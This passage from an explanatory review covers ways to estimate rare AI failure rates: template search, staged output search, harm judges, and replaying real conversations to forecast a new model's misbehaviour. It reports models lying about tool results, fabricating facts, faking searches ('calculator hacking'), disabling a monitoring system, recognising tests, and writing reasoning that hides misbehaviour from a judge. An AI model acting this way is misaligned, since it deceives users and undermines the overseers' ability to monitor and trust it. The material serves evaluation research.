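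In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 possible versions, and treated every version as equally likely. They had the model solve each problem several times and used its most common answer.

In three pairs of model and template, a single value in one blank accounted for most of the failures:

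- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86% of failures on a problem about mixing sugar and water occurred when the water part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.
- For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, 82% of failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a fraction was 2/7.
- For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of failures on a problem about harvesting fruit occurred when the size of the field was 35.

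Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues use to tune their proposal model. Over ten rounds, the method makes the values that appear in failures increasingly likely to be drawn. At the end, they mix in some of the original distribution to limit the weights.

The juggling template has 31 possible fractions. If the learned distribution gives 2/7 a probability of 1/2, a failure on 2/7 counts as (1/31) / (1/2), or about 0.065 of a failure. The other 30 fractions share the remaining half equally, so a failure on any of them counts as (1/31) / (1/60), or about 1.9 failures.

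The best choice is to pick 2/7 about 28% of the time, but this would cut the number of problems needed only about threefold, because the other 18% of failures are scattered across 30 fractions. Kim and colleagues' method can also adjust the other blanks. With 24 answers per problem, it reduced the number needed for this model and template by a factor of 4.5 to 5.4, depending on how much of the original distribution they mixed in.

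The largest saving, a factor of 156, came from Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 answers per problem. There, nearly every failure involved the same multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in one of the problem's 540 versions. The overall failure rate was about 0.095%, so the model must have got that multiplication wrong about half the time. With four or eight answers per problem, the saving for the same model and template was at most 3.5-fold. For all other pairs of model and template, it ranged from nothing to 17-fold. These figures use whichever batch size turned out best, which a tester would not know in advance.

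Taking the most common answer removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. This makes the failures look more like set B, where one query always fails, than set A, where every query fails occasionally. But chatbot users normally get a single output, so voting would hide slips that can reach them, such as a harmful output to a query that the model nearly always refuses. Kim and colleagues say that their method may work less well without voting, and that it may not help when failures have no clear pattern.

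The search also has to find some failures by chance before it can learn from them. Kim and colleagues left out nine model-template pairs that had no failures in about 100,000 problems. The lowest failure rate they estimated was about one in 6,000, well above the one in 100,000 that corresponds to "five nines" (99.999%) reliability.

### Reaching severe outputs in stages

If failures vary in severity, a tester can start from mild ones and work towards the worst. Eshra and colleagues do this with a method called RareTrap, which they tested on outputs that were extremely long or repetitive. Such outputs waste computing power but are not otherwise harmful.

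RareTrap needs a source of prompts that it can vary gradually. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model, the surrogate. The resulting prompts are mostly jumbles of words, but a small change in the numbers tends to give a similar prompt. For output length, the search works as follows:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the model being tested and measure the outputs.
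2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest outputs. The shortest of those outputs sets a threshold that about one prompt in ten reaches.
3. Starting from each of the 100, make nine small random changes in turn, undoing any change that brings the output below the threshold. Together with the original 100, this gives 1,000 samples from the prompts above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new samples until at least a tenth of them reach the target length.
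5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an output of at least 20,000 tokens. The table shows the stages, and its last share is calculated from the published estimate.

| Stage | Threshold in tokens | Share of the current samples that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.335 |

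The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The search used 3,700 prompts, with 1,000 at the start and 900 in each later stage. Naive sampling with 3,700 prompts would find 1.2 such outputs on average, and none 29% of the time. RareTrap's advantage grows as the event gets rarer. It would need about 5,500 prompts to estimate a probability of one in a million, while naive sampling would need millions.

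The method needs only prompts and outputs, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%, and in nearly all of those cases the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. For Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, so that estimate applies to the model and the filter together.

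Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with naive sampling in four set-ups. In all four, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from naive sampling. They make no claims about accuracy at much lower probabilities, where a known weakness of this kind of search could matter more. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when failures lie in several separate regions, the search can get trapped in one and give an inaccurate total. For example, the search could miss a type of prompt that gets either very short or endless outputs, because there are no moderately long outputs to lead the search towards it.

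The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an output of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate, but 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Prompt length can also matter. For Qwen3-14B, doubling the prompts from 40 tokens to 80 raised the estimate for highly repetitive outputs from 0.04% to 1.2%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

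### From long outputs and wrong sums to harm

The same weights or products work for any kind of failure, so they give an average harm rate if a judge's verdict replaces the wrong answer or the overlong output. The search saves the most computation when a few recognisable types of query cause most of the harm, because it can concentrate on them. It saves much less when many queries each have a small chance of a harmful output, as Angell and colleagues found for several models.

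Another problem with searching in stages is that harm may not come in degrees. If a judge scores nearly every refusal as zero, the cutoff for the top tenth of outputs is also zero and doesn't narrow the search. Something similar happened in one of Eshra and colleagues' tests, where the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages. They give no probability for that run, and they warn that tied scores can bias the estimate.

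*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother measure. It uses the activations inside a judge model to score how close each output comes to known harmful ones. Converting these scores into a harm rate requires labelled examples from the same kind of queries. When the type of attack changed, the error was about 42% with the old conversion and about 3% after redoing it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that the method can measure rare harm, because the harm was rare mainly by assumption. They multiplied the success rate among attackers, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. A few hundred ordinary samples would be enough to measure that success rate reasonably well, and a tenfold error in the assumed share would cause a tenfold error in the overall rate. They acknowledge that their setup is not a model of how users behave and that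 open-ended deployment is beyond the scope of their work.

The query distribution is the hardest thing to supply. A tester can specify one using random tokens, templates or surrogate models, but no formula describes what real users will ask. A developer can still use an artificial distribution to compare two models, or to find which details of a query cause failures and then fix those failures. Kim and colleagues suggest using the values their search finds as training data for such fixes.

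To get a rate closer to real use, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the query distribution. A language model trained to imitate users would assign every query a probability, so a tester could calculate the importance weights. Those weights would vary widely for long queries, as they do for long outputs in importance sampling over outputs. The estimate would also measure the harm rate for the model's imitated queries rather than real users' queries. If the model never learned to produce some rare kind of request, the estimate would leave out the harm from it, however many queries the tester drew.

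## Predicting real-world rates from benchmarks and replayed conversations

A developer that already runs a chatbot has a large supply of queries from real users, which the search methods lack. Williams and colleagues used queries from OpenAI's users to test two ways of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. One converts benchmark scores into rates. The other, deployment simulation, has the new model answer queries from earlier conversations. Both forecast the average rate of misbehaviour rather than the risk from the worst queries. Unusually, the study compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

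### From a benchmark score to a production rate

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include scores on a benchmark called Challenging Prompts. Its prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so models fail on it far more often than in normal use. The gap depends on the kind of harm. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content on 3.9% of the relevant benchmark prompts and in 0.089% of real replies, a ratio of 44. For self-harm, the ratio was about 940.

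Because no single factor converts a score into a rate, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of nine kinds of disallowed content:

ln q = α ln x + β

Here x is the failure rate on the benchmark and q is the share of real replies that contain the harm. They fitted α and β to three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), then put GPT-5.4's benchmark failure rate into the formula. If α is 1, halving the benchmark failure rate halves the forecast.

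Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the published figures for sexual content show how badly this can go.

| Model | Benchmark failures | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 53.9 forecast, 110.2 actual |

Among the first three models, a worse benchmark score went with a lower real rate, so the fitted line slopes the wrong way (α is about −0.96). GPT-5.4 had the worst score of the four, so its forecast was low, but its actual rate was the highest. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes the wrong way.

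A benchmark on which the model never fails causes a different problem, because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate from K failures on N prompts as (K + ½)/(N + 1). GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4. The forecast depends heavily on the benchmark's length, and would have been about six times lower if GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt on a benchmark ten times as long. For extremism, none of the four models failed any prompt, so the benchmark could not rank them, although the actual rate rose from 0.8 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

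A longer benchmark would still miss new kinds of failure, because its prompts are the ones that earlier models got wrong. Suppose an old model added pineapple mainly to recipes for tropical pizzas, and the benchmark consists of requests for those. A new model that leaves pineapple out of tropical pizzas but starts adding it to plain ones will score better on the benchmark, even though it does worse in real use.

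### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids this selection by using an ordinary sample of conversations. It has five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
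5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Each query here is a whole conversation up to a user's message, and the model answers it once. This works for forecasting the mean rate, but it does not show which queries are dangerous.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The sample left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want to hide what they are doing may be more likely to use Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data, so the rates may not hold for them.

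GPT-5 Thinking judged only the final reply. Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also means a forecast can accurately predict how often the judge flags replies without accurately predicting how often they are harmful. For the rarest categories, false positives could make up most of the flagged replies in both samples.

The simulation also covers only one reply from the new model. The older model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never responds to the new model. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

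### What the GPT-5.4 forecasts got right

The main test covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the rest were forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about a tool's results. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They corrected two mistakes in the baselines after seeing the outcomes.

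Williams and colleagues give results for all three stages. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of flagged replies. For each baseline, the table shows the number of behaviours for which replay gave the better forecast. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts | Better than assuming GPT-5.2's rate | p | Better than the benchmark | p |
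|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Replay did better than the benchmark at every stage, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.047 suggests. Williams and colleagues say the final result is not confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Replay's pre-release forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, did not clearly beat the benchmark.

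Nearly all of replay's final advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In those categories the fitted line either sloped the wrong way or relied on a benchmark score of zero failures. A conversion based on more models and prompts might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against this regression than against benchmarks in general.

Replay was also better than the benchmark at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues made the replay predictions by comparing simulations of the new and old models. Over three successive releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the benchmark in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, replay was right for 84% of changes of that size.

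The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where the benchmark showed no failures for either model and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as wrong. The extremism rates are uncertain, since GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 amounts to about four flagged replies in 200,000 conversations. Of the 14 smaller changes, replay correctly predicted the direction of 8 and the benchmark 9, so neither did much better than chance.

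### What they got wrong

Replay was no more accurate than the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual, GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Benchmark forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
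| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | none |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | none |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | none |

Replay correctly forecast a threefold increase in lying about tools, which the old rate could not have shown. But it greatly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts, and that error cancelled out the success under the study's scoring rule.

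The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour was 21 times more common than forecast. The forecast would have led OpenAI to expect it to become much rarer than it was with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

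They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

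Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better when rates changed substantially, which is when it matters. It was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This comparison favours replay, because the old rate is guaranteed to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group, and a developer does not know in advance which behaviours those will be. The results suggest that replay can detect some large changes, but that its own errors are large enough to cancel out the benefit when little has changed.

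Replay also tended to underestimate disallowed content, with forecasts that were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds.

### Unfaithful replay and changed queries

A forecast can miss because users sent different queries after the release or because the model behaved differently in the simulation than in real use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying its own conversations with it:

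forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual)

The first ratio in the product compares two rates that both come from replay with GPT-5.4, so it shows the effect of changed queries. The second compares replay with real use on the same kind of queries, so it shows how faithful the simulation is.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose that after a release, 40 in 100,000 pizza recipes contain pineapple. Replaying conversations from after the release gives a rate of 20 in 100,000, and replaying older ones gives 30. The simulation halves the rate, but using older queries raises it by half, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

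For GPT-5.4, unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly faithful replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves real users. They have since addressed this difference. A software cause would be encouraging, because a developer has more control over its own software than over its users.

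But the small effect of changed queries was measured on a single release, and other figures in the paper suggest that it can be larger. The simulated rate of sexual content for GPT-5.2 was 37.8 per 100,000 in the retrospective forecast and 100.3 in the comparison with GPT-5.4. The second simulation apparently used later conversations, though changes to the replay software could also explain part of the difference. Real rates also drifted while a model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week within one release than they changed between releases. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the drift.

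These comparisons also do not cover a release that changes what people use the model for. If a new model is the first that can run a business's accounts, old conversations will contain few requests to do so.

Faithful replay is hardest for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files, and letting an untested model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the response to each command. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to outside services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the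 simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

A model can also sometimes tell test queries from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. This probably does not explain the errors of the Challenging Prompts baseline, though, since those prompts also come from real conversations.

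### How rare a harm replay can detect

OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would produce one case on average. The behaviour would have to occur in at least one reply in 2,000 for the replay to produce around 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

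Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, because someone has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Even with 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. They found no such behaviours for GPT-5.4. The evidence that the audit works is a single retrospective case. It would have detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared and was fairly common.

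The methods that extrapolate tails or sample rare outputs are meant for harms whose rates are well below these limits. If users send a billion messages a day, a harm that occurs once in 200,000 messages happens 5,000 times a day, and one that occurs once in ten million happens 100 times. A replay of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing the rarer harm. Replay is therefore suited to measuring the everyday failures that make up most of a model's misbehaviour, but it provides almost no information about a rare catastrophe.

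Williams and colleagues suggest extending replay to rarer harms by replaying risky conversations more often, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This is easier with stored conversations than with artificial queries, because the developer can count how much of the real traffic is risky and does not need a formula for the distribution of user queries. Suppose a quick filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, one in 100,000 of those leads to harm, and unmarked conversations never do. The overall rate is then one in ten million. Replaying 100,000 risky conversations would produce one harmful reply on average, compared with 0.01 from a random sample of the same size.

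A filter that marks some risky conversations as safe will usually make the estimate too low, as a poor proposal model does.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when its volunteers were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions from replaying 100,000 of them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, according to OpenAI. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time.

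An average error below a factor of three is surprisingly small for conversations that are two or three years old, but some forecasts missed by much more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were on average about 37 times larger than for the others. Since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses must have produced much of that average.

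The collection's contents partly explain this. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so few could show what a model does during a long task. WildChat conversations still reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, which shows that old conversations can reveal a failure that the older models did not have.

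A second obstacle for outsiders is that they usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one category, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

### Forecasts and outcomes in system cards

A forecast published before release lets outsiders check a developer's judgement afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) publishes such forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family. For example, it predicts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. It also predicts 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would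 appear to have changed.

The card also checks the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. A developer can run this check before release, but it does not measure error caused by changes in the queries.

The card does not report how the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards. A developer could reasonably improve its method between releases and still keep the old version running long enough to score its forecasts. The card does include a rough check for coding agents used inside the company. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed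 an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. The card's sections on model safety and alignment contain no forecasts for ChatGPT conversations and do not report how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

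The comparison of 34 with 73 also assumes that the judge is equally good at catching misbehaviour by both models. The judge relies on the model's written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, according to the same card. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks in which neither model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this comparison cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.
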